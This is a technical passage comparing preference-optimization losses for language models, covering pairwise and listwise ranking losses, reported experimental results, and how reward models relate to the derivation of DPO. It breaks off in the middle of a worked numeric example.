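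The middle term favors the preferred response, since f′(0) is negative, and the last term keeps the policy near the reference model. Their relative strength depends on β times the ratio |f″(0)/f′(0)|. The ratio is 1 for the squared loss and ½ for the logistic loss, so the logistic loss needs about twice the β for the same regularization. The losses differ more when h is large, where the logistic loss still favors increasing h slightly, the hinge loss has zero gradient, and the squared loss favors reducing h.

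They trained models on human comparisons of summaries and used an 11-billion-parameter preference model as the judge. They varied β and the learning rate for each loss and evaluated the model every 2,000 steps. As the policy moved away from its starting point, its win rate rose and then fell. All six losses produced similar curves, with peaks of similar height at similar distances. The squared loss and a truncated version of it did best with β near 1, and most of the others with β near 10. This difference is larger than the factor of two, which isn't surprising because the approximation holds only at small h.

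A second test used PaLM 2, a general language model from Google, to judge 2,000 summaries. The losses were again about equally good, and the choice of β mattered more than the choice of loss. Both tests used one task and AI judges, but each loss was tuned over a wide range, unlike in many comparisons of named methods.

Comparisons of complete methods give larger differences. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* gives benchmark results for Llama 3 8B Instruct of 28.9 with DPO, 26.9 with IPO and 22.9 with SLiC-HF, each with an error margin of about 1.6 points. The intervals for DPO and IPO overlap, and SLiC-HF is clearly behind. But SLiC-HF also differs from the other two in its score, which is a plain log-probability without a reference model, and in its extra cross-entropy term, so its lower result can't be attributed to the hinge.

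CORE's results from 2026 have the same limitation on a smaller scale. Lei and Liang trained Qwen2.5-7B on 274 household instructions and tested it on 68 from five kinds of task that were absent from training:

| Method | F1, whole goal | F1, relations between objects | F1, actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, most likely token at each step | 0.716 | 0.606 | 0.628 |
| Earlier ranking-trained model, choosing among candidates | 0.726 | 0.615 | 0.653 |
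| DPO | 0.735 | 0.613 | 0.681 |
| CORE, choosing among candidates | 0.736 | 0.642 | 0.653 |

CORE and DPO performed equally well overall. CORE did better on relations, which its quality label emphasizes, and DPO did better on actions. CORE trained on 73 comparisons and DPO on 41. Lei and Liang ran each method once, with different learning rates, and had repeatedly inspected the 68 test items during the work.

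Some of CORE's lead over SFT comes from choosing among up to nine outputs instead of writing one. For the earlier ranking-trained model, that choice alone raised F1 from 0.712 to 0.726. Always choosing the best available candidate would have given 0.823, so choosing by the trained scores missed much of the possible gain. This may be partly because training included few comparisons, since at least 201 of the 274 training instructions yielded no worse candidate to compare with the best one.

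### Whether the size of a quality gap should count

A fixed margin requires the same lead for B over C, whose labels differ by 0.1, as for A over D, whose labels differ by 0.8. This seems wasteful, and it is risky when the labels are noisy, because near-ties are the pairs most likely to be mislabeled. With a margin proportional to the quality gap, a mislabeled near-tie stops contributing to the loss as soon as the wrong candidate is slightly ahead. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) similarly criticizes IPO's single target for pushing too hard on pairs that are nearly equal in quality and too little on pairs with a clear winner.

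This works, however, only if a score difference of 0.1 means about the same for every input, which is doubtful for ROUGE. Human rankings don't show how large the differences are at all. BRIO's rank distance needs only an order, but it depends on which other candidates are in the list. If three more candidates fall between B and C, the required lead of B over C grows from λ to 4λ, although neither text has changed.

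Among these studies, only Zhao and colleagues' directly tests whether to use the sizes of quality differences, and its results slightly favor ignoring them. RRHF did well with no margin, and CORE's margin is too small to show whether margins help. Researchers are still trying size-based margins in logistic losses. *AMaPO* (2025) describes a variant of DPO that sets each pair's margin to the difference between the two responses' reward-model scores. This makes most sense when the reward model's scores have a consistent scale across prompts. For rankings from people, or labels from several judges with different scales, using only the order is safer.

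Label noise also affects the choice of loss. If a label is wrong and the model strongly disagrees with it, with a lead of −5, the pair has a weight of 1 under a hinge and 0.99 under the logistic loss. Under the squared loss with a target of 0.1, its weight is 10.2, so a few bad labels can dominate an update. The squared loss is therefore best suited to fairly clean preferences and a policy that has to stay close to its reference model. A hinge gives a pair no weight once its lead passes the margin, which helps when candidates are stored and training passes over them several times. The logistic loss keeps widening the lead on pairs that are already in order, and needs early stopping or a well-chosen β to limit this. Tang and colleagues' results suggest that a developer who can do only limited tuning should tune β before trying another loss.

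## Losses that use the whole ranked list

A listwise loss has terms that depend on the whole list, whereas a pairwise loss treats each comparison separately. A listwise loss can therefore use the ranking more fully, but one misplaced candidate can also affect the training signal for the rest.

### A ranking as a series of choices

The Plackett–Luce model describes a ranking as a series of choices. Someone picks the best candidate from the full list, then the best of those that remain, and continues until one is left. At each step, the probability of picking a candidate is proportional to exp(s), where s is its score. For K candidates with scores s₁ to s_K, from best to worst, the correct ranking has probability

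P = exp(s₁)/[exp(s₁) + … + exp(s_K)] × exp(s₂)/[exp(s₂) + … + exp(s_K)] × … × exp(s_K₋₁)/[exp(s_K₋₁) + exp(s_K)]

With two candidates there is only one choice, and the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model:

exp(s₁)/[exp(s₁) + exp(s₂)] = 1/(1 + exp(−(s₁ − s₂))) = σ(s₁ − s₂)

The Plackett–Luce loss is −log P, where P is the probability of the full ranking under the Plackett–Luce model. In search engine research, this loss is called ListMLE. With log-ratio scores, it is the listwise form of DPO. Liu, Qin and colleagues show that preference ranking optimization (PRO), an earlier method for training on ranked responses, also uses this loss.

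In the running example, the per-token scores are −1.20 for A, −1.00 for B, −1.30 for C and −0.80 for D. The correct ranking takes three choices:

| Correct choice | Candidates remaining | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A | A, B, C, D | 0.217 |
| B | B, C, D | 0.338 |
| C | C, D | 0.378 |

The product is about 0.028, which gives a loss of 3.59. Guessing uniformly among the 24 possible orders would give a loss of 3.18, so the model does slightly worse than guessing.

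At each choice, a gradient step works like cross-entropy over the remaining candidates. It pushes the correct candidate up by 1 minus its probability and each of the others down by its own probability. If all four scores were equal, the total pushes would be:

| Candidate | Plackett–Luce | All-pairs logistic |
|---|---|---|
| A (best) | +0.75 | +1.5 |
| B | +0.42 | +0.5 |
| C | −0.08 | −0.5 |
| D (worst) | −1.08 | −1.5 |

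The logistic loss gives every pair a weight of 0.5, so its pushes are symmetric. Plackett–Luce splits the weight of each choice among the remaining candidates. A's comparisons with B, C and D each have a weight of 1/4, B's with C and D each have 1/3, and C's with D has 1/2. A takes part in only one choice, so its upward push can never exceed 1, while all three choices push D down. The first two choices push C down by 1/4 and 1/3, and the last pushes it up by 1/2, so its pushes nearly cancel out.

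The comparison between the two worst candidates therefore has more weight than any other single comparison. This emphasis is odd for a model whose users see only its best output. The first choice as a whole still contributes the most to the loss (1.39 of the 3.18) because it involves the most candidates.

### Using the size of the labels

Plackett–Luce uses only the order of the labels. Liu, Qin and colleagues point out that it treats three responses labeled 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 the same as three labeled 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. Plackett–Luce also has to break ties between equal labels.

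The softmax loss, known as ListNet, uses the labels' sizes. It divides each label by the sum of the labels to get a target share, and then trains the candidates' relative probabilities toward those shares:

L = −(t₁ log p₁ + … + t_K log p_K), where tᵢ = ψᵢ/(ψ₁ + … + ψ_K) and pᵢ = exp(sᵢ)/[exp(s₁) + … + exp(s_K)]

Here ψᵢ is candidate i's quality label. The running example's labels of 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1 give target shares of 0.43, 0.29, 0.24 and 0.05. The loss is lowest when the model's shares match these targets exactly, which happens when A's score leads B's by log(0.9/0.6) = 0.41, C's leads D's by log(0.5/0.1) = 1.61, and so on for the other pairs. If a lead grows larger than its target, the loss pulls the scores back together. If only one candidate has a nonzero label, the loss is the same as the Plackett–Luce loss term for choosing that candidate first.

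LambdaLoss starts from the all-pairs logistic loss and multiplies each pair's term by a weight. The weight is the amount by which a ranking metric would change if the two candidates swapped places in the model's current order. The usual metric is discounted cumulative gain (DCG), which adds up a gain for each candidate, divided by a discount that grows with its position:

DCG = G₁/log(1 + τ₁) + … + G_K/log(1 + τ_K), where Gᵢ = 2^ψᵢ − 1

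The number τᵢ is candidate i's place when the model's scores determine the order. The weight for a pair is

Δᵢⱼ = |Gᵢ − Gⱼ| × |1/log(1 + τᵢ) − 1/log(1 + τⱼ)|

It is large when the labels differ a lot and one of the candidates is near the top. The model currently ranks the four candidates D, B, A, C. With natural logarithms, the weights are:

| Pair | Current places | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 3 and 2 | 0.066 |
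| A over C | 3 and 4 | 0.045 |
| A over D | 3 and 1 | 0.573 |
| B over C | 2 and 4 | 0.029 |
| B over D | 2 and 1 | 0.236 |
| C over D | 4 and 1 | 0.281 |

Swapping A and D would raise the DCG from 1.46 to 2.03, close to the maximum of 2.06, so this pair has by far the largest weight. Swapping B and C would hardly change the DCG.

The weights also change during training. If D's score fell below the other three, B and A would move up to first and second place. The weight of A over B would then rise from 0.066 to 0.187, although neither score had changed. This dependence on the rest of the list makes LambdaLoss listwise, even though its formula is a sum over pairs.

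At the current scores, the losses push the candidates as follows:

| Candidate | All-pairs logistic | Plackett–Luce | Softmax | LambdaLoss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (best) | +1.62 | +0.78 | +0.21 | +0.40 |
| B | +0.43 | +0.40 | +0.02 | +0.11 |
| C | −0.28 | +0.18 | +0.04 | +0.14 |
| D (worst) | −1.77 | −1.36 | −0.28 | −0.65 |

The proportions within a column matter more than its overall size, because the learning rate can offset differences in size. All three listwise losses raise C, while the logistic loss lowers it. The comparison of A with D supplies 48% of the total pairwise push in LambdaLoss and 19% in the logistic loss.

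### Seven losses on the same lists

In *LiPO*, Liu, Qin and colleagues tested seven losses on summaries of Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset) and Anthropic's dialogue data. They fine-tuned a 770-million-parameter T5 model for each task, sampled eight responses to each prompt, and labeled them with an 11-billion-parameter reward model, using the averaged win probabilities described earlier. Every loss used log-ratio scores with β = 0.05, and the pairwise losses used every pair in the list.

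Two of the losses were pointwise, meaning that they fit each response's score to its own label without comparing responses. The table shows how often each trained model's output beat the target text in the fine-tuning data, according to the reward model and to PaLM 2:

| Loss | Reddit: reward model | Reddit: PaLM 2 | Dialogue: reward model | Dialogue: PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise squared error | 49.43% | 39.94% | 57.55% | 21.97% |
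| Pointwise sigmoid | 64.14% | 49.28% | 71.35% | 25.72% |
| Softmax | 75.40% | 58.60% | 73.21% | 28.87% |
| Pairwise hinge | 87.23% | 67.16% | 89.68% | 42.07% |
| Pairwise logistic | 88.52% | 67.09% | 91.11% | 44.80% |
| Plackett–Luce | 88.27% | 67.13% | 90.61% | 43.25% |
| LambdaLoss | 90.60% | 68.26% | 92.60% | 47.90% |

The pointwise losses did worst. This may be partly because they set a target value for every score. With β = 0.05, squared error requires a response labeled 0.5 to become e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times as likely as under the reference model, and even poor responses have positive labels.

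The softmax loss also did badly. Liu, Qin and colleagues explain that it works best when few items have nonzero labels, as with clicks on search results. Eight responses from a fine-tuned model are all fairly plausible, so their target shares are close together.

Plackett–Luce did no better than the pairwise logistic loss, so modeling the whole ranking did not help by itself. LambdaLoss came first in every column. Its lead in the reward-model columns is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same reward model labeled the training responses and selected the final checkpoints. In the PaLM 2 evaluation, LambdaLoss led the logistic loss by 3.1 percentage points in dialogue but by only 1.2 points on Reddit, where the 95% confidence intervals overlap.

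Human raters also compared outputs from the models trained with the last three losses. Three raters judged each item, and the majority decided which output was best. Items without a majority counted as ties.

| Loss | Reddit: chosen as best | Reddit: quality (1 to 5) | Dialogue: chosen as best | Dialogue: quality (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise logistic | 19% | 3.63 | 20% | 3.66 |
| Plackett–Luce | 16% | 3.67 | 20% | 3.66 |
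| LambdaLoss | 40% | 3.80 | 27% | 3.72 |

People and PaLM 2 both favored LambdaLoss, but people saw the larger difference in summaries and PaLM 2 saw it in dialogue.

LambdaLoss also came first in two other tests, though its leads were small. With an 11-billion-parameter T5 policy and PaLM 2 as the judge, LambdaLoss had win rates of 83.79% on Reddit and 69.81% in dialogue, 1.0 to 1.4 points above the logistic loss. On OpenAssistant, where people had ranked three responses to each prompt, the win rates were 27.10% for LambdaLoss, 25.48% for the logistic loss and 23.54% for Plackett–Luce. The validation set had only 155 prompts, so LambdaLoss's lead over the logistic loss is about two and a half prompts.

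Liu, Qin and colleagues also tested the two factors in LambdaLoss's weights by setting the label difference to 1 for every pair in one version and the position difference to 1 in another. Keeping both factors worked best on both datasets. This is better evidence for using label sizes than the earlier comparison of hinge margins, although it comes from one team and one kind of label.

### What splitting a ranking into pairs loses

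OpenAI trained the reward model for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, by splitting each human ranking into all its pairs. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) compares this method with fitting the Plackett–Luce likelihood to each whole ranking. The paper assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features and that people's rankings follow the Plackett–Luce model.

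Under these assumptions, as the number of rankings grows, both methods converge to the true reward, but the full likelihood's estimates have lower variance. Zhu and colleagues' error bounds for a limited number of rankings favor splitting when lists are longer, but they think this is because their analysis of the full likelihood is loose.

Splitting a ranking into pairs keeps the order but treats the pairs as independent comparisons. With three equally good candidates, three independent comparisons have eight equally likely outcomes. Two of these are cycles, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. The pairwise model therefore assigns a quarter of its probability to outcomes that no ranking can produce.

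Splitting a ranking into pairs can make the estimates only slightly less precise. If each candidate has its own score to estimate and all are equally good, using every pair raises the variance of the estimates by about 6% with four candidates and 13% with eight, compared with fitting the whole ranking at once. Keeping just one random pair from each ranking of four would multiply the variance by 3.8. Most of the benefit of a ranking therefore comes from using all of it, even when it is split into pairs.

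The theoretical advantage also depends on the rankings coming from successive choices. *LiPO* ranked outputs by averaging a reward model's pairwise judgments, so there is little reason to expect the Plackett–Luce likelihood to recover anything lost in the pairs. This fits the near-tie between the two losses.

Haldar, Xing and Song (2026), in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, found a small advantage for Plackett–Luce over pairwise DPO after the same number of training steps. They measured the rank correlation between a model's per-token scores and the target order of five responses. For a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters, the correlation was 0.113 with Plackett–Luce and 0.100 with DPO, with standard errors below 0.002. A ranked example contains five responses and a pair contains two, so if the batches held the same number of examples, the Plackett–Luce model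 was trained on more text in each step. This could account for some of the difference.

### Learning from the top choices

A developer can use only part of the ranking by keeping the first few choices in the Plackett–Luce product. With one choice, the loss compares the best candidate with all the rest and ignores the order of the rest. *STAIF* (Hong, Cheng et al., 2026) uses this version to train models to follow instructions with several requirements. The preferred response meets every requirement. To get the others, *STAIF* removes or reverses requirements about matters such as tone and generates responses to the altered instructions. Because the order of these responses doesn't matter, nobody has to decide whether ignoring one requirement is worse than ignoring another.

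*Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025) extends this idea to other models of how people choose, in a framework called ranked choice preference optimization (RCPO). One of these models, Mallows-RMJ, uses only each candidate's rank. The probability of choosing a candidate is proportional to φ^d, where d is the number of better candidates in the set and φ is between 0 and 1. With four candidates and φ = 0.5, the probabilities are 0.53, 0.27, 0.13 and 0.07, no matter how far apart the candidates are in quality.

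The resulting loss counts how many candidates outscore the best one. A count has no useful gradient, so Tang and Feng replace each yes-or-no comparison with a sigmoid:

L = c(x) × [σ(s₂ − s₁) + … + σ(s_K − s₁)], where c(x) = −log φ(x)

The factor c(x) gives more weight to prompts where preferences are expected to be clear. It is estimated from how concentrated the model's next-token probabilities are.

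This loss pays the most attention to close pairs. Apart from the factor c(x), the push for a pair with lead d is σ(d)σ(−d), which is 0.25 when the scores are tied and 0.007 when the lead is −5 (against 0.99 for the logistic loss). A wrong label that the model strongly disagrees with therefore has little effect, but the loss is also slow to correct a pair that the model gets badly wrong. (With log-ratio scores, every pair starts as a tie.)

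For a test on Llama 3 8B Instruct, Tang and Feng generated five responses to each prompt in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and ranked them with a reward model. These are win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with and without the correction for length:

| Loss | Preference data | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | One pair | 41.2% | 40.2% |
| DPO | All pairs implied by the top two | 33.0% | 38.5% |
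| SimPO | One pair | 44.2% | 38.8% |
| Plackett–Luce | Best of five | 41.3% | 48.1% |
| Plackett–Luce | Top two, in order | 40.1% | 47.7% |
| Mallows-RMJ | One pair | 39.3% | 48.7% |
| Mallows-RMJ | Best of five | 39.2% | 51.2% |
| Mallows-RMJ | Top two, in order | 42.0% | 53.0% |

All-pairs DPO, which splits the ranking into pairs, scored 7.1 percentage points lower here than Plackett–Luce on the length-controlled measure, given the same top-two information. It also did worse than DPO with a single pair, and a loss of statistical efficiency can't explain that. The outputs in the extra pairs may have been closer in quality and more often mislabeled, or the extra pairs may have led to overtraining. In *LiPO*, however, using all the pairs worked better than sampling one at a time.

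The advantage of Mallows-RMJ depends heavily on whether the win rate is adjusted for length. With the top two responses, it beat single-pair DPO by 12.8 points in the raw win rate but by only 0.7 points in the length-controlled win rate, and SimPO was ahead of both. The drop suggests that longer answers account for much of the raw gain. The length-controlled win rate of Mallows-RMJ was lower than DPO's on Gemma 2 9B (55.6% against 58.0%) but higher on Mistral 7B (29.6% against 23.3%).

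### Training with wrong rankings

One misplaced candidate can affect several terms of a Plackett–Luce loss. If a poor response is wrongly placed first, the first choice pushes it up and every better response down. Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, address this by assuming that an adversary can replace the given ranking with some probability ρ. The loss becomes

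L = (1 − ρ) × (loss for the given ranking) + ρ × (loss for the worst possible ranking)

Wu, Qian and colleagues prove that sorting the candidates from lowest to highest score gives the worst ranking, so there is no need to check all K! orders. In the running example, the worst ranking is C, A, B, D, with a loss of 3.74. With ρ = 0.1, the combined loss is 0.9 × 3.59 + 0.1 × 3.74 = 3.61.

The worst-case term always penalizes the model's current order, which limits how far apart the scores can move. With two candidates and ρ = 0.05, the loss is lowest when the better one's score is higher by log(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.9. If the gap is larger than that, training reduces it.

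Wu, Qian and colleagues tested the loss on UltraFeedback prompts with four ranked responses each, after deliberately corrupting the training rankings. "Near-tie" errors swap the two neighboring responses with the closest scores, and "top-rank" errors move a lower response to first place. They measured agreement with clean rankings by Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. These results are for Qwen3-8B:

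| Training rankings | Pairwise DPO | Plackett–Luce | Robust, ρ = 0.05 | Robust, ρ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.316 | 0.362 | 0.347 | 0.340 |
| Near-tie errors in all | 0.281 | 0.322 | 0.327 | 0.319 |
| Top-rank errors in 40% | 0.302 | 0.321 | 0.329 | 0.293 |
| Top-rank errors in all | 0.039 | 0.103 | 0.146 | 0.076 |

Errors at the top of a ranking did far more damage than errors between nearly tied outputs. Even when every ranking had an error at the top, Plackett–Luce did better than DPO, probably because the rest of the list still contained some correct information.

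With ρ = 0.05, the robust loss slightly lowered accuracy on clean rankings and raised it on corrupted ones. The gain was small except when every ranking had a false winner, which would be an extreme failure in practice. The gain also disappeared at ρ = 0.10, so a developer would need clean validation rankings to choose ρ.

### Separating high-ranked from low-ranked responses

The losses proposed by Haldar and colleagues, called f-RPO, don't model the probability of a ranking. They are based on f-divergences, a family of measures of how much two probability distributions differ, which includes the KL divergence. The two distributions here describe "good" and "bad" responses, and a single response can contribute to both:

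1. Pick a rank i, with probability proportional to the number of candidates below it. The response at that rank counts as good.
2. Pick a lower rank j, with probability proportional to its distance from i. The response at that rank counts as bad.

For four candidates, this gives:

| Candidate | Share of the good distribution | Share of the bad distribution | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (best) | 0.50 | 0 | +0.50 |
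| B | 0.33 | 0.08 | +0.25 |
| C | 0.17 | 0.28 | −0.11 |
| D (worst) | 0 | 0.64 | −0.64 |

Training adjusts the implicit reward r, the scaled log-ratio of policy to reference probability, to separate the two distributions. In the version based on total variation, a bounded measure of difference, the push on each response is half the difference in the table times σ(r)σ(−r). At the start of training, these pushes are roughly proportional to those of Plackett–Luce with equal scores. Later, each push depends only on the response's own reward and shrinks as that reward moves away from zero.

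In the version based on reverse KL divergence, the loss for each response is

(good share) × e^−r + (bad share) × r

The upward push on a good response is its good share times e^−r, where r is its reward, so the push grows as the response becomes less likely relative to the reference model. At a reward of −2, it is 7.4 times as strong as at zero. The loss therefore counteracts a fall in the probability of good responses, while a loss based only on score differences may not.

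Haldar and colleagues prove that, at the optimum, the implicit rewards rank outputs in their true order of quality. The policy's probabilities follow the same order if β is small enough for the rewards to outweigh the reference model's preferences.

They trained base models, which had no earlier instruction tuning, on five ranked responses per prompt. An AI judge then compared each trained model's answers with those of its own base model:

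| Loss | Qwen 1.5B | Llama 8B | Gemma 2B | Llama 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f-RPO, total variation | 81.2% | 55.3% | 65.8% | 94.8% |
| f-RPO, reverse KL | 70.1% | 51.2% | 69.1% | 88.3% |
| Mallows-RMJ | 58.8% | 50.8% | 61.7% | 83.2% |
| Plackett–Luce | 56.5% | 48.6% | 51.3% | 68.9% |

The gains over Plackett–Luce are large for three of the models, but the win rates are measured against an untuned base model, which is a weak baseline. For Llama 8B, Plackett–Luce's win rate was below 50%, and the best loss reached only 55.3%.

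The choice of divergence also matters. On the smallest Qwen2.5 model, the reverse KL and total variation versions reached rank correlations of 0.165 and 0.149, while four other divergences gave 0.093 to 0.105, below the 0.113 for Plackett–Luce. Even the reverse KL version put only 56.7% of pairs in the right order, compared with 51.6% for the base model.

These comparisons omit LambdaLoss, the best loss in *LiPO*, and so do the main results of Tang and Feng and of Wu, Qian and colleagues, so it is unclear whether the newer losses improve on it.

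### Lists with a known order

Most of these lists come from a reward model, whose ranking may be wrong. Blume, Uzkent and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Rank Caption Chains for Video-Text Alignment*, built lists whose order is much more certain. A language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, starts with a detailed video caption and adds one error at a time, such as a wrong object or action. Each new caption keeps all the errors of the one before it, so the quality falls at every step. The captions also keep the same structure and similar lengths, which removes two easy ways to tell them apart.

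Blume and colleagues trained two small video-language models, PerceptionLM-1B and Qwen2.5-VL-3B. DPO used the top two captions in each chain, multi-preference optimization (MPO) compared the top caption with all the rest, and Plackett–Luce ranked the full chain. They also tried a pairwise hinge loss without a margin on the full chain. Claude scored new captions from 1 to 10:

| Loss | PerceptionLM: relevance | PerceptionLM: descriptiveness | Qwen2.5-VL: relevance | Qwen2.5-VL: descriptiveness |
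|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 7.57 | 7.59 | 7.33 | 7.25 |
| MPO | 7.57 | 7.59 | 7.35 | 7.27 |
| Hinge, all pairs | 7.58 | 7.72 | 7.34 | 7.36 |
| Plackett–Luce | 7.67 | 7.72 | 7.46 | 7.40 |

The hinge loss is the fairest comparison for Plackett–Luce because both use the whole ranking. It produced the same gain in descriptiveness as Plackett–Luce for PerceptionLM and most of the gain for Qwen2.5-VL, so that improvement came mainly from the longer list. Only Plackett–Luce improved relevance, which measures how accurate the caption's statements are. The hinge loss scored slightly higher on the order of events for Qwen2.5-VL (7.79 against 7.75).

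All these differences are small. When people compared PerceptionLM captions for 100 videos, they preferred those from Plackett–Luce to those from MPO 53% of the time and to those from DPO 56% of the time. With so few videos, neither result is clearly different from an even split. On VDC, an outside captioning benchmark, Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy was between 45.3% and 45.5% with all three losses.

The gain also required training the part of the model that processes the video. With that part frozen, Plackett–Luce reached a relevance of only 7.34 for Qwen2.5-VL, about the same as DPO. A model can't learn from a ranking loss to separate two captions if its representation of the video lacks the detail that distinguishes them.

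### How many candidates to rank

In *LiPO*, most losses worked better with more than two responses in the list, but only LambdaLoss improved steadily up to eight. Its weights may explain this, since more of the pairs in a longer list are near-ties, and LambdaLoss gives those pairs little weight.

Haldar and colleagues also found that ranking more responses helped, for both Plackett–Luce and their total variation loss. They kept only rankings in which neighboring responses had clearly different reward-model scores. Blume and colleagues likewise generally got better captions from longer chains, where the order was known from how the chains were built.

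Tang and Feng varied both the number of responses and how many of them to rank, using the Mallows-RMJ loss:

| Responses | Ranked choices | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 39.3% | 48.7% |
| 3 | 1 | 40.3% | 50.5% |
| 3 | 2 | 39.6% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 1 | 39.2% | 51.2% |
| 5 | 2 | 42.0% | 53.0% |
| 5 | 3 | 41.1% | 52.6% |
| 5 | 4 (full ranking) | 39.9% | 51.1% |

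With five responses, ranking the top two worked best, and ordering the rest made the results slightly worse. The raw win rates have standard errors of about 1.7 points, so the differences between neighboring rows are uncertain. Tang and Feng suggest that the lower places are harder to order and add noise. Going from two to five responses increased training time from 2.3 to 3.5 hours, while the number of ranked choices barely changed it.

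People's ability to compare many texts at once may limit human rankings. Zhu and colleagues cite a recommendation that people rank no more than seven options.

Wu, Qian and colleagues found that a longer list does not always help when a reward model ranks fresh responses during training. The reward model ranked the trained Qwen3-8B's answers above the starting model's 67.2% of the time after training with two responses per prompt, and 65.6% of the time with four responses and the ordinary Plackett–Luce loss. The robust loss with ρ = 0.05 raised these figures to 69.5% and 71.9%, so more of the improvement came from allowing for wrong rankings than from lengthening the list.

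## How ranking losses relate to reward models

Many of the rankings in these experiments came from a reward model, and developers also train reward models with a ranking loss. A reward model and a policy trained with a ranking loss can share the same data, loss and starting weights, and differ only in how they compute the score.

### Training a reward model from comparisons

A reward model usually starts as a copy of the SFT model. At each token, a language model computes a list of numbers called a hidden representation, and its output layer turns this list into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Developers replace this layer with one that produces a single number, and use the number at the end of the response as the reward. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, calls this an explicit reward model. An implicit reward model instead derives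 its reward from a language model's probabilities.

The training data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a record of which response people preferred. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the preferred response y⁺ beats the rejected response y⁻ with probability σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where r is the reward. Training makes the recorded preferences as probable as possible by minimizing

L = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

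If the preferred response scores 2.0 and the other 0.5, the model gives the recorded preference a probability of 82%, and the loss is 0.20. Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 give the same probability and loss because the difference is still 1.5. The comparisons therefore determine the gaps between rewards for a given prompt, but determine the rewards themselves only up to a constant. This constant can differ for each prompt because each comparison is between two responses to the same prompt.

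*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced DPO, notes that two reward functions that differ only by a constant for each prompt predict the same preferences. They also lead reinforcement learning to the same best policy, because the constant adds equally to every response. The constant does matter when comparing rewards across prompts, where a reward of 3 on one prompt may not mean a better answer than a reward of 1 on another.

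Raters often rank several responses at once. For InstructGPT (2022), OpenAI's raters ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. Nine responses make 36 pairs, and each response appears in eight of them. When OpenAI shuffled the pairs from all prompts together, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data because it had trained on the same responses repeatedly. OpenAI therefore put all the pairs from one prompt into the same batch and averaged their losses. This also reduced computation, since the model had to process each response only once, so nine responses took nine forward passes instead of 72.

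A reward model can also learn from the whole ranking through the Plackett–Luce likelihood. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs, 2026) compared this method with learning from pairs on a simulated robot arm. A vision-language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, ranked sets of three, four or five images of the arm by progress on the task. One reward model learned from the full rankings and another from all the pairs they implied, with the same number of queries. Neither method was consistently better, which matches the near-tie between the Plackett–Luce and pairwise logistic losses in *LiPO*. In two of the three tasks, one or the other had the highest average success rate among the methods that learned from preferences.

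### The same loss with a different score

Replacing r in the reward model's loss with a score computed from the policy's probabilities gives the pairwise logistic loss from the earlier sections:

| | Explicit reward model | Ranking-trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Loss for a pair | −log σ(score of y⁺ − score of y⁻) | −log σ(score of y⁺ − score of y⁻) |
| Source of the score | One number from a separate output layer | The log-probabilities of the response's tokens |
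| Effect of a higher score | None on what any model writes | The response becomes more likely, or more likely relative to the reference model |
| Able to write text | No | Yes |

(With per-token scores, raising the score of a response of fixed length also raises its probability.)

Yuan and colleagues point out that if people label the responses, RRHF's hinge loss trains the policy as a reward model.

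The derivation of DPO gives a reason to use one particular score as a reward, the scaled log-ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's. The shared formula alone doesn't explain why a policy's probabilities should be a sensible reward.

### Deriving DPO

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first trains a reward model, then trains a policy to earn a high reward without moving too far from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues rearrange this objective so that it no longer requires a separate reward model.

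1. **State the goal.** For each prompt x, the policy π should maximize the average reward minus a penalty:

   average over y drawn from π of [r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x))]

   The average of the log-ratio is the KL divergence from the reference model. The constant β sets how strongly the penalty counts.

2. **Find the best policy.** Define

   π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β)/Z(x)

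   Here Z(x), the normalizer, is the sum of π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) over every possible output, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. With this definition, the quantity in step 1 equals

   β log Z(x) − β × (KL divergence of π from π*)

The first term does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so π* is the best policy.

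3. **Solve for the reward.** Taking logarithms in the definition of π* and rearranging gives

   r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

4. **Subtract two rewards.** Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same term β log Z(x), and it cancels:

   r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) = β log(π*(y⁺ | x)/π_ref(y⁺ | x)) − β log(π*(y⁻ | x)/π_ref(y⁻ | x))

5. **Put the difference into the reward model's loss.** Replacing the unknown π* with the policy in training, π, gives the DPO loss:

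   L = −log σ(β log(π(y⁺ | x)/π_ref(y⁺ | x)) − β log(π(y⁻ | x)/π_ref(y⁻ | x)))

The cancellation in step 4 makes the method practical, because nobody can sum over every possible output to compute Z(x). Reinforcement learning avoids the sum by sampling outputs and adjusting the policy toward those with higher rewards, while DPO avoids it by comparing only outputs for the same prompt.

With only three possible outputs, one can check each step. Suppose that β = 1 and that the outputs have these probabilities and rewards:

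| Output | Reference probability | Reward | Best policy's probability | Log-ratio | Log-ratio + log Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.20 | 2 | 0.47 | +0.86 | 2 |
| Fair | 0.50 | 1 | 0.43 | −0.14 | 1 |
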